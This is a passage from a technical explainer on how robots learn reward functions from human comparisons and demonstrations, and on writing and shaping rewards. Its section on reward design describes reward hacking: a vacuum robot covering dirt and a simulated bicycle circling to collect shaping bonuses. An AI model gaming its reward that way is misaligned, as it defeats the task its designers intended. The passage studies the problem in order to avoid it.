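The method still needs a short list of features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) used ten simple averages of a swimming robot's movements and motor commands in simulations with up to 200 queries. When the true reward was a weighted sum of these ten numbers, the Gaussian process learned it more slowly than the simpler model.

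### Planning the queries before the first answer

The methods described so far choose each query after receiving the previous answer. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, plan a whole set of queries in advance. They use optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing measurements that make the estimates as precise as possible.

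For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, statisticians measure this precision with the Fisher information matrix. If two options differ by $\Delta$ in their features and the person picks the first with probability $p$, the query adds

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The designer doesn't know $p$ before asking, so Schacht and colleagues use its average value, which is 1/2 when nothing favours either of the two options.

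Suppose a robot's movement has two features, speed and smoothness, and each query can show a difference of 2 in one of them. A query then adds ¼ × 2² = 1 to the information about that feature. Two queries about speed add 2 for speed and 0 for smoothness, while one query about each adds 1 to both. A common criterion, the A-design, minimises the sum of the inverses of the information values, which represents the total squared error. If the information about each feature starts at 0.1, the sum is 1/2.1 + 1/0.1 = 10.5 for the first plan and 1/1.1 + 1/1.1 = 1.8 for the second. The second plan is much better because it provides information about the weights of both features.

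There are usually far too many possible trajectories to search. Schacht and colleagues instead calculate how often a few policies should visit each state, and they prove that their algorithm finds the best solution to this approximate problem when there are finitely many states. The calculation requires a known transition model. Using 1/2 for $p$ also overstates the precision gained from comparing very different options, because the answers are often easy to predict. An adaptive variant replaces 1/2 with estimated probabilities after each batch of answers.

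The experiments tested the method on image generation, not on robots, and no people took part. In one experiment, the language model GPT-4.1-mini chose which of four images best matched a style such as "watercolor". After 10 to 50 rounds of six choices, the learned reward predicted about 60 per cent of new choices, against 25 per cent for guessing. Random queries gave worse predictions when there were fewer rounds.

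### Changing the surroundings as well as the behaviour

A robot's surroundings limit which comparisons it can show. Suppose the shortest route to a customer is 100 metres long, with $x$ metres of asphalt, and a paved detour is 150 metres long. Each metre adds 1 to a route's penalty, and each metre of asphalt adds an extra $a$. The person prefers the detour if $100 + ax > 150$, or $a > 50/x$. If the whole short route is asphalt, the answer shows whether $a$ is above 0.5. With only 25 metres of asphalt, it shows whether $a$ is above 2. In a fixed neighbourhood, the robot may be unable to ask the more useful question.

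Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, therefore let the algorithm design the surroundings too, as others had done for demonstrations. CRED (Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design) builds a query as follows:

1. It samples reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far and keeps a varied selection.
2. It computes the best trajectory for each of them.
3. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the best pair.
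4. It repeats the search in other simulated surroundings, using the results so far to decide which to try next, and shows the best pair it has found.

The researchers first tested CRED with ten simulated users, each with a different reward function. The final correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.998 for landing a spacecraft in wind, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for choosing a delivery route.

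They then compared three methods in a study with 25 people, who answered six queries per task. One alternative method showed random runs in random surroundings. The other showed runs based on the current estimate of the reward, with some random variation. The table gives medians.

| | CRED | Random runs | Runs based on the current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
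| Correlation with the true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED was more accurate than random runs on the table task, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also told participants what to teach, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the participants weren't expressing their own wishes. They judged arrows drawn on pictures of the scene, not a moving robot.

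The delivery task shows why tests with people are necessary. With simulated users, random runs in random surroundings were competitive with CRED, partly because the runs didn't have to reach the customer and so covered more kinds of terrain. People found such runs harder to interpret, a difficulty that a simulated user doesn't have because it is given the features directly.

### Informative queries can show poor behaviour

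The main objection to maximising information gain is that the most informative query may compare two behaviours that nobody wants, as runs C and D illustrate. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem persists as the robot learns. Suppose the person's true weights are (1, 0) and the algorithm has almost found them. It is least able to predict the answer when both behaviours have the same estimated score, and it also selects for behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Behaviours with the features (0, 1) and (0, −1) meet both conditions. Their true scores are 0, while a behaviour with the features (1, 0) would score 1, so the person sees no progress even though the estimate keeps improving.

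Asking a person to compare two poor behaviours may be acceptable if the robot will use the reward in many different situations, since it then has to know how bad the poor options are. It wastes the person's time when the aim is to find one good behaviour, such as a comfortable walking pattern for somebody wearing an exoskeleton. Early in training, though, every behaviour may be poor. The e-puck researchers note that the person must then be able to tell bad from very bad, or the algorithm has nothing to guide it.

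One approach is to include a good behaviour in every query. APRIL always compares the new run with the best one so far. Bıyık and colleagues (2023) fix one trajectory as that with the highest estimated reward and choose the other for its information gain. They compared this restricted version with the unrestricted one in simulations with 50 reward functions, measuring how far the best trajectory found fell short of the true best. In a driving task, the restricted version did better at first, but the unrestricted one overtook it after enough answers, probably because the restricted version can miss a good trajectory in a region wrongly estimated to be poor. The restricted version did better throughout on a swimming robot, and the two differed little on a task of throwing an object into a basket. The restriction also cut the time to choose a query from over 80 seconds to 0.12 seconds, which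 matters if a person is waiting.

CRED limits the problem in another way, by showing only trajectories that are each the best for some plausible reward function. As the estimate improves, both trajectories should become good. However, the computation is heavy because CRED searches over surroundings as well as trajectories.

Showing only good behaviours can create the opposite problem, because two good behaviours may be nearly equal. Bıyık and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling, which compares the last winner with the best trajectory under a randomly drawn plausible reward function. It produced worse trajectories than either of their own versions in the driving and swimming tasks. They suggest that its queries often paired trajectories with similar rewards, which made the simulated answers noisy.

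CMA-ES has the same weakness. It samples behaviours from a normal distribution around its current guess, and each ranking moves the distribution towards the behaviours the person preferred. The behaviours improve over time, but many lie close to the centre and look alike. Dennler and colleagues' CMA-ES-IG (IG stands for information gain) samples many candidates, divides them into groups and shows the centre of each group, so the person ranks behaviours that are both promising and visibly different. As the distribution narrows, the group centres also move closer together, so the choices may still become difficult near the end, when they matter less.

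In simulations, Dennler and colleagues found that CMA-ES-IG worked well even with inconsistent answers and large numbers of features. They also had people who weren't robotics experts teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot called Blossom to express its state through gestures. The participants preferred CMA-ES-IG to the alternatives for finding behaviours they liked.

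## What do demonstrations provide, and what do they assume?

The robots in the last section start with almost no information about what the person wants, and each two-way comparison adds at most one bit on average. A demonstration can contain far more information. Somebody who steers a robot through 20 steps, with five possible actions at each step, picks one of $5^{20}$ sequences, or about 95 trillion. But part of that choice comes from habit, clumsiness or chance, so an algorithm needs assumptions about the demonstrator to infer what the person wants.

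### Copying actions or inferring a reward

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behavioural cloning trains a function to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and the robot then takes the predicted action. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain the actions, then computes a policy for that reward.

Copying demonstrations requires neither a reward nor a transition model, so it is a convenient starting point. The real robots that ReWiND, RoboReward and Robometer improved in 2025 and 2026 all began with a policy trained on demonstrations.

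A copied policy can fail when the robot or its environment changes. In the corridor, a copying algorithm learns to send the command for a step to the right. If somebody swaps the wires for left and right, this command moves the robot away from the goal. An algorithm that has inferred a reward of 1 at the goal only needs a corrected transition model to work out the new commands. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that a reward is often easier to specify than the steps of a task, but that even inserting a peg using a camera requires a complicated reward. Learning the reward from demonstrations avoids writing it by hand.

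### A demonstrator who usually picks better actions

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat each action as evidence about the demonstrator's reward function. They assume that people pick better actions more often:

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{e^{\eta\, Q^*_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\eta\, Q^*_r(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ if the reward function is $r$, and $\eta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. Three steps from the goal in the corridor, stepping right has value 0.729, staying 0.656 and stepping left 0.590. With $\eta = 10$, the person picks these actions 58, 28 and 14 per cent of the time. With $\eta = 50$, they step right 97 per cent of the time, and with $\eta = 0$ they choose at random.

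Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward function after a demonstration:

$$P(r \mid \text{demonstration}) \propto P(r) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, r)$$

The prior, $P(r)$, is how plausible the reward function was beforehand. The transition probabilities cancel out because they are the same for every reward function.

Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible. The first gives a reward of 1 at the goal, and the second gives 0 everywhere. A person steers the robot three steps to the goal. With $\eta = 10$, the first function gives these steps probabilities of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.63, which multiply to 0.22. Under the second, the three available actions are equally good at every step, so the product is $1/27$, or 0.037. The demonstration raises the probability of the first function from 50 to 86 per cent.

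There are far too many reward functions to check one by one, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use random sampling:

1. The algorithm draws a reward function and a value of $\eta$ from the prior.
2. It computes the policy that a demonstrator with these settings would follow.
3. It calculates how likely that policy makes the demonstration.
4. It replaces the current sample with the new one if the new one explains the demonstration better, and sometimes even if it doesn't.

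After 10,000 rounds, the samples approximate the probabilities in Bayes' rule.

Because the method allows for mistakes, the robot can do better than the person who taught it. A demonstrator with $\eta = 10$ steps towards the goal only about 60 per cent of the time, but a robot that infers the goal is on the right can step right every time.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested this with simulated demonstrators in 100 random mazes and 100 other random environments. Their main method consistently produced better policies than the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. On average, the three earlier methods they tested didn't improve on the demonstrator. However, the simulated demonstrators made mistakes according to the formula the algorithm assumed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

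### Who can demonstrate, and what their mistakes look like

Learning from demonstrations assumes that somebody can demonstrate the task, which may be impossible in a robot swarm. To demonstrate one robot's part in docking, a person would have to steer it while the other robots reacted as they would under the finished controller, which doesn't exist yet. The undocking experiment that Meunier and colleagues proposed avoids this problem.

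The formula for mistakes also excludes habits. It treats every mistake as independent and makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do, and that people facing risky choices consistently take too much or too little risk. Averaging doesn't remove such errors. If somebody always drives too close to the car in front, a hundred demonstrations will make the algorithm more certain that they prefer driving that way.

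A single value of $\eta$ also can't describe a person who is still learning the task.

The robot must also be able to represent the goal. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and many later methods do the same. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a robot arm that attaches legs to a chair. The designer might supply features for the arm's distance from the chair and the angle of the leg. If the person also cares how firmly the leg is attached, but no feature measures this, no choice of weights can express that preference.

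Mehta and Losey instead use a neural network, which can learn a reward without predefined features. This removes one source of error, but because the network is more flexible, many more reward functions can fit the same demonstrations.

### A reward of zero explains everything

Even flawless demonstrations leave the reward uncertain. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of 0 everywhere always belongs to this set, because it makes no action better than any other.

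For the policy $\pi$ to be optimal, no single departure from it may lead to better states on average. When rewards depend only on the state, this means that for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} \big[\,p(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) - p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big]\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; 0$$

Each value $V^\pi(s')$ is a weighted sum of rewards, so these conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. Setting all the rewards to 0 satisfies them all, whatever the policy.

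The Bayesian calculation could still count the demonstration against the zero reward, because it assumes that a person with nothing to gain acts at random. An algorithm that assumes only that the demonstrator acts optimally can't count it against the zero reward, because a person who doesn't care where the robot goes might happen to steer it to the goal every time.

Other reward functions cause more practical trouble. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a maze in which the demonstrator always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, but if the path passes through another square, $y$, the demonstrator may also like $y$, just less than $x$. More demonstrations in the same maze can't show which explanation is right.

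Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward only changes the units. Adding the same constant to every state's reward also makes no difference in Amin and Singh's setting, where runs never end. (The constant matters when the robot can end a run, as it did for the corridor robot that never finished.) Amin and Singh therefore rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They show that if two reward functions still differ after rescaling, they would lead to different behaviour in some environment, so a demonstration in that environment can distinguish them.

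### Choosing where the person demonstrates

In Amin and Singh's maze, an experimenter can move the walls. Suppose that in the new layout $x$ is 11 steps away and $y$ is 4 steps away in another direction, and the demonstrator goes to $y$ and stays there. Because $y$ is 7 steps closer, the demonstrator may choose it even if its reward is smaller. With a discount factor of 0.9, the choice implies that the reward at $y$ is at least $0.9^7$, or 48 per cent, of the reward at $x$. A layout in which the demonstrator still chooses $x$ would give an upper limit on this ratio.

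If the experimenter could make any action lead anywhere, a few experiments would reveal the whole reward function. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states with a knockout tournament, in which the demonstrator chooses whether to stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. One experiment can test many pairs at once. In every other state, the demonstrator then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble between the best state and the worst.

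Suppose that a state's reward is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The demonstrator prefers it to an even chance of the best state but not to a 75 per cent chance, so its reward lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The next experiment offers a 62.5 per cent chance, and each further one halves the interval again. For 100 states, about 21 experiments would determine every reward to within 0.01. Choices between gambles therefore show how far apart the states' rewards are, which a ranking of the states can't. The method works only if the demonstrator never makes a mistake. It also requires more control over the environment than anyone has in practice, as Amin and Singh accept.

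They also tested a more realistic version in which the experimenter can only place walls. For each maze in a sample, the algorithm estimates how many of the remaining reward functions would be ruled out if the demonstrator behaved in the least informative way. It then picks the maze that would rule out the most by this estimate.

The test used simulated grids of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth 0. The researchers measured the largest error on any square, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, even the best of many settings left an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.97 when the mazes were chosen at random and 0.27 when the algorithm chose them. With an error of 0.97, a square worth 1 could look almost the same as one worth nothing. But the algorithm used the demonstrator's choice in every square of each maze, which takes much more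 than one run.

### Demonstrating where the robot would do worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment in which the robot's uncertainty would cost it the most. With $T$ for the environment, they solve

$$\max_T \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_r\left[\,V^*_{r,T} - V^\pi_{r,T}\,\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the regret, which is how much worse the policy $\pi$ does than the best policy for the reward function $r$. The algorithm averages the regret over the reward functions that are still plausible and assumes the robot uses the policy with the lowest average.

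The corridor with the side door illustrates this. The demonstrator has walked to the goal, which fits either a reward of 1 at the goal or a penalty of 1 for each step outside it. In the plain corridor, walking to the goal is best under both, so the regret is 0 and another demonstration there would teach the robot nothing.

Suppose the experimenter can add a door, three steps from the goal, that ends the run with no further reward or penalty.

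| Reward function | Return from walking to the goal | Return from leaving through the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.729 | 0 |
| −1 for each step outside it | −2.71 | −1 |

If the two functions are equally likely, walking to the goal has an average regret of 0.86 and leaving has 0.36. Even the better policy has some regret, so the algorithm prompts for a demonstration with the door. One good demonstration there is enough to identify the right function.

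Measuring regret also avoids some useless experiments. A maze that nobody can solve has a regret of 0, because no policy does better than any other. Uncertainty about a square that no good policy would visit doesn't add to regret either.

In a simulated maze with three goals and patches of lava, the algorithm found all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds of two demonstrations each. When the maze stayed the same, the demonstrator visited only the nearest goal. Randomly generated mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some had no solution.

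The researchers then used four simulated control tasks. They gave each method 50 demonstrations and tested it in new environments with different walls, gravity or body measurements. In the table, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 is the demonstrator's.

| | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Inferred reward, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
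| Inferred reward, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copied actions, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments helped on most tasks. The benefit of choosing them carefully was less certain, since random environments did about as well on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, copying the demonstrations beat every method that inferred a reward, probably because the same swimming stroke still works when the body or gravity changes. Inferring a reward is worth the effort only if the change in the environment calls for different actions.

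A designer has to build these environments, and a person has to demonstrate the task in each one. For a real robot, that may mean rearranging a room several times. Amin, Jiang and Singh study an alternative in which the tasks are not designed, and the person gives a demonstration only when the robot's behaviour surprises them. CRED, from 2026, applies environment design to comparisons instead of demonstrations, so the person does not have to perform the task.

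### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what an algorithm could learn from unlimited data. If two reward functions produce identical demonstrations, no algorithm can use demonstrations to tell them apart. This ambiguity is harmless for a particular use of the reward if the robot would get the same result with every reward function that fits the data.

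For instance, the corridor's two reward functions are interchangeable until somebody adds the side door. Adding a reward shaping term is harmless even when the transition probabilities change.

When the reward depends on an action's outcome, uncertainty about that outcome adds another kind of ambiguity, because the Bellman equation uses only the average reward of each action. Suppose that pouring a drink succeeds half the time, and that a person values a success at 15 and a spill at −5. If nothing else depends on the outcome, they will act as if both outcomes were worth 5. A steadier arm that succeeds 90 per cent of the time should be worth 13 per drink to them, but a robot that has inferred that both outcomes are worth 5 would still value it at 5, and would have no reason to use it if that took any extra effort.

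The demonstrations also provide no information about the reward for a move that was impossible at the time. If a wall blocks a passage during training, the inferred reward for going through the passage could be anything, and the robot may act on it once the wall is gone.

### One demonstration, then questions

Asking people to compare behaviours can resolve some of this ambiguity. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced DemPref, which uses demonstrations for a rough estimate of the reward and comparisons to refine it. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum $\langle w, \Phi(\xi)\rangle$ of known features. Before the first question, the algorithm estimates the weights as

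$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \langle w, \Phi(\xi_i)\rangle\Big)$$

where $w$ has a length of at most 1 and $\beta$ reflects how much the algorithm trusts the demonstrations. It then picks questions that should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

This formula should divide the exponential for each demonstration by a sum over all possible paths, because the probability that a person chooses one path should depend on the other paths they could have chosen. That sum depends on the weights and doesn't cancel.

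Suppose a demonstrated path scores 3 for distance from an obstacle and 1 for speed, and the only alternative would have scored 3 and 5. The person's choice suggests that they dislike speed, but the formula still makes a positive weight on speed more likely. With a small $\beta$, the initial estimate is weak enough for later answers to correct it.

In a longer account of DemPref, Bıyık and colleagues prove that demonstrations should come before questions. The content of a demonstration doesn't depend on what the robot already knows, whereas the robot can adapt its questions to what it has learned. If it asked first, it might ask about something the demonstration would have shown anyway.

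In simulations, one demonstration and ten questions produced as good an estimate as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a reaching task with a robot arm. Three demonstrations didn't always help more than one. In the reaching task they made the estimate worse, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of those demonstrations.

### Fifteen people and a Fetch robot

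Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to train a Fetch robot, which has an arm with seven joints. Six had experience in robotics, but none had used the system before. The arm had to get as close as possible to a target without hitting a block, while staying low over the table. Each person trained the robot in two ways, in varying order:

- **Inverse reinforcement learning** used five demonstrations, which the person gave by steering the arm with a keyboard.
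- **DemPref** used one such demonstration and 15 comparisons.

The researchers chose these numbers because both methods learned the reward about equally well from a simulated person. For each learned reward, they trained a policy in simulation and showed the participant three runs on the real robot, with the objects in a different arrangement.

The participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they would rather use DemPref again. Both differences were statistically significant ($p = 0.02$). They also gave the DemPref robot significantly higher ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for how well it accomplished the task. Their ratings of how easy the two methods were to use didn't differ significantly ($p = 0.30$). Several people complained that they had to wait about 45 seconds for each question, or 11 minutes for 15 questions.

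Poor control of the arm explains some of the gap. Many participants struggled with the keyboard, and the method that used five demonstrations relied on their steering much more than the method that used one did. Both methods did equally well with a simulated person, which also suggests that human error contributed to the gap.

In many cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations didn't try to reach the target. Clumsy steering doesn't obviously explain these failures, which were the worst. Palan and colleagues found that the algorithm had often given too much weight to avoiding the block. In one test arrangement, the block was closer to the robot than in training, so the learned penalty for approaching it outweighed the reward for reaching the target. Five demonstrations in one arrangement had not shown how to balance the two. Designed environments are meant to reduce this ambiguity, which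 a skilled operator's demonstrations might also have left.

If the demonstration-only method used the formula above, the missing sum may also have distorted its weights, and the method had no later answers to correct them. To separate these causes, the researchers could have let people guide the arm by hand or collected the five demonstrations in different arrangements. The study didn't include a robot trained only on comparisons, so it doesn't show how much the single demonstration helped.

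### Ranking demonstrations to go beyond them

A person who can't demonstrate a task well may still know which of their attempts was best. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns from ranked demonstrations. It trains a neural network to give each state a reward, using the Bradley–Terry model so that higher-ranked demonstrations get a higher total reward. The robot then learns a policy to maximize that reward.

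This can let the robot perform better than any of the demonstrations. Suppose a person plays a game three times and passes 10, 20 and 30 obstacles. A copying algorithm learns to play like the person, but T-REX can learn a reward that increases with the number of obstacles passed, and a robot trained on that reward may pass 60. On Atari games and simulated robot tasks, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

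Extrapolating from rankings is risky because a trend may not continue. If a person ranks drives at 20, 30 and 40 kilometres an hour from worst to best because the slower ones held up traffic, the learned reward may still be rising at 140.

D-REX, the 2019 method described earlier, adds random actions to a copied policy and ranks the runs by their level of noise, so no person has to rank them. It then learns a reward in the same way as T-REX. Like the falling bicycle, D-REX gets its comparisons from behaviour that the designer expects to get worse, but it compares runs with different amounts of noise rather than states in one run.

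Noise makes behaviour worse only if the copied policy is already better than chance. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor always stops one square short of the goal. A perfect copy also stops there and never collects the reward. With some random actions, the robot will sometimes reach the goal, so the noisier runs are better, but D-REX would rank them as worse and learn a reward that favours stopping short. The researchers' check of the ranking against the true reward is therefore important evidence for the method.

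Mehta and Losey make a similar assumption, though their algorithm doesn't copy a policy. It creates variations of a demonstrated movement and trains the network to score the original higher. This suits a careful demonstrator, whose movement random changes would rarely improve. But if the person's hand stops five centimetres from the target, almost half of all small random shifts would bring it closer, and the algorithm would train the network to score those improvements lower than the original. Their method also learns from corrections, so the person can push the robot's arm the last five centimetres on the next attempt.

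## When is it better to write the reward function down?

A person has to push a robot's arm the last five centimetres because the robot doesn't know where the movement should end. If a sensor can detect that the hand has reached the target, the designer can write a reward of 1 for reaching it, and nobody needs to give demonstrations or corrections. Writing the reward down makes most sense when success is easy to detect, the surroundings are likely to change and the robot can practise.

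A written reward function is easy to inspect. For example, "1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere" fits on one line, and a colleague can object to it before the robot moves. By contrast, Meunier and colleagues had to study 4,800 weights to see what their follower robot had learned to look for.

A written reward also doesn't limit the robot to behaviour that somebody has shown or ranked. SARSA learned from its own trials to drive the mountain car backwards first, even though the reward was for reaching the hilltop and not for reversing.

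### A locked door changes values but not rewards

Wirth and colleagues call a reward function a "transferable and compact" definition of the task. A value function is harder to transfer because it depends on both the goal and the layout of the surroundings.

Suppose a robot stands between two squares, A and B. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. All other squares give 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Square A is two steps from the goal through a door, and square B is four steps from it along a passage that avoids the door. Then somebody locks the door. The shortest route from A now takes six steps, going back past the robot and through B.

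| | Square A | Robot's square | Square B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, before and after | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value with the door open | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Value with the door locked | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.656 |

A robot that uses the old values steps to A and stays there, because no square within reach has a higher value. Correcting its transition model doesn't help, because A still has the highest value even though the model now predicts that the door won't open. A pseudo-value function learned before the change has the same problem, since the correct order of A and B has reversed. A robot with the reward function and the corrected model can solve the Bellman equation again and walk to B.

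The reward function works in a new situation only if it includes everything that matters there. For example, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal doesn't penalize the robot for breaking down a door to get there.

### Finding the goal by chance

If the robot gets a reward only at the goal, every run that misses the goal has a return of 0, so the return doesn't distinguish a near miss from a run that never came close. If success takes one particular sequence of 20 actions, with three choices at each step, a random attempt succeeds about once in 3.5 billion tries.

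*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) reports the effect in simulated robot arms. The arms received a reward of 1 for each step in which an object was in its goal position. When an arm found the goal by chance, it soon learned the best policy, but in many training runs the arm never found the goal and learned nothing. If a real robot can't make that many failed attempts, its designer needs a simulator or has to add hints to the reward.

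### Four ways to get the numbers wrong

Wirth and colleagues identify four sources of trouble in reward design, and hints are one of them. The best known is reward hacking, in which the robot collects the reward without doing the task. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner earns a reward when its camera sees no dirt, so it covers the dirt up.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected a reward whenever the circle took it closer to the goal.

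The same mistake is possible in the corridor. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for each step to the right and nothing for a step to the left. From three steps away, walking to the goal gives a return of 2.08, including 0.729 for the goal. Stepping right and left forever gives 2.63, so the robot gets a higher return by never reaching the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm intended their bonus as guidance, a technique called reward shaping. Wirth and colleagues list shaping as a separate difficulty because the same reward function must then both specify the goal and help the robot reach it.

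The designer has to choose a finite penalty even for an outcome that seems to deserve an infinite one, such as a patient's death in a cancer treatment problem. If every treatment carries some risk of death, an infinite penalty gives them all an expected value of minus infinity, and the algorithm can't choose between them. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death lowers a treatment's expected value by 0.1, so the algorithm will accept that risk for any benefit above 0.1.

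Trade-offs make a reward function hard to write when the designer knows what matters but not how much. A delivery robot should be fast, save electricity and avoid scratching furniture, but few people could say how many extra seconds it should take to avoid a scratch. Designers therefore try several weightings and pick the one that produces the best behaviour. To do this they compare trajectories, much as in preference-based learning.

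### Guidance that can't change the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of hint that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state a potential, $\Phi(s)$, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the robot receives its usual reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

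Over a run of $n$ steps, the discounted hints add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the run never ends, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0. Either way, the hints add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the robot does. Every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. This holds even when outcomes depend on chance, because the sum is the same in every possible run. Without discounting, a bicycle that rides in a full circle earns 0 from the hints.

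The condition on final states is easy to miss. Suppose the corridor has a side door three steps from the goal that ends the run with no reward. If the designer gives the state behind the door a potential of 1 and every other state 0, leaving through the door is worth 0.9, more than the 0.729 for walking to the goal. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that the condition also applies to runs that stop at a time limit.

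Ng and colleagues also show that no other form of hint is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged unless the designer knows more about the task. Skalse and colleagues later described all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

The ideal potential is $V^*$. In the corridor, the hint for each action would then equal its advantage, which is 0 for stepping right and negative for staying or stepping left. The robot could tell which action is best without waiting to reach the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers some evidence that this helps. In 100 simulated tasks, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from advantages estimated from preferences than from the true reward. The advantages were estimated from 100,000 simulated preferences that contained no mistakes.

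A designer who knew $V^*$ wouldn't need the hints, but a rough estimate can also guide the robot. Klassen describes a grid in which every step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square ten steps away has a potential of −12.5.

### A learned order as the potential

A pseudo-value function could supply this estimate, and the guarantee holds even if the function ranks the states incorrectly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a similar construction for computer proofs, in which the potential is any increasing function of the true value. The paper treats this as an ideal because the true value is unknown.

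In the locked-door example, the old values are the wrong potential. They make the robot try the wrong way first, but they don't make it better to stay there. Suppose the robot still gets a reward of 1 at the goal. The hint is 0 for stepping to A and −0.139 for stepping to B, so the robot first goes to the locked door. Each step of waiting there then gives a reward of −0.081. From the robot's original square, waiting forever gives a return of −0.729, while walking to the goal through B gives −0.139.

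This combination requires more than AIPoL does, because the designer has to detect success and the robot has to practise. But the designer no longer has to trust that the learned order is right, and needs to write a reward only for the goal.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why the effect of errors fades. Q-learning keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action and adjusts it after each step. If these estimates are in a table, adding the hints has the same effect on learning as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the starting estimates and leaving the reward alone. A bad potential is therefore equivalent to bad starting estimates, which experience can correct. But Wiewiora warns that if the starting estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

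The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a pseudo-value function with the right order will speed up learning. A ranking fixes neither the gaps between scores nor their overall level, and both affect how the robot explores. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving from a state with a potential of 0.9 to a better one with 0.95 gives a hint of −0.045, so the robot loses reward for making progress. Müller and Kudenko (2025) use exponentially growing potentials, which keep the order but widen the gaps.

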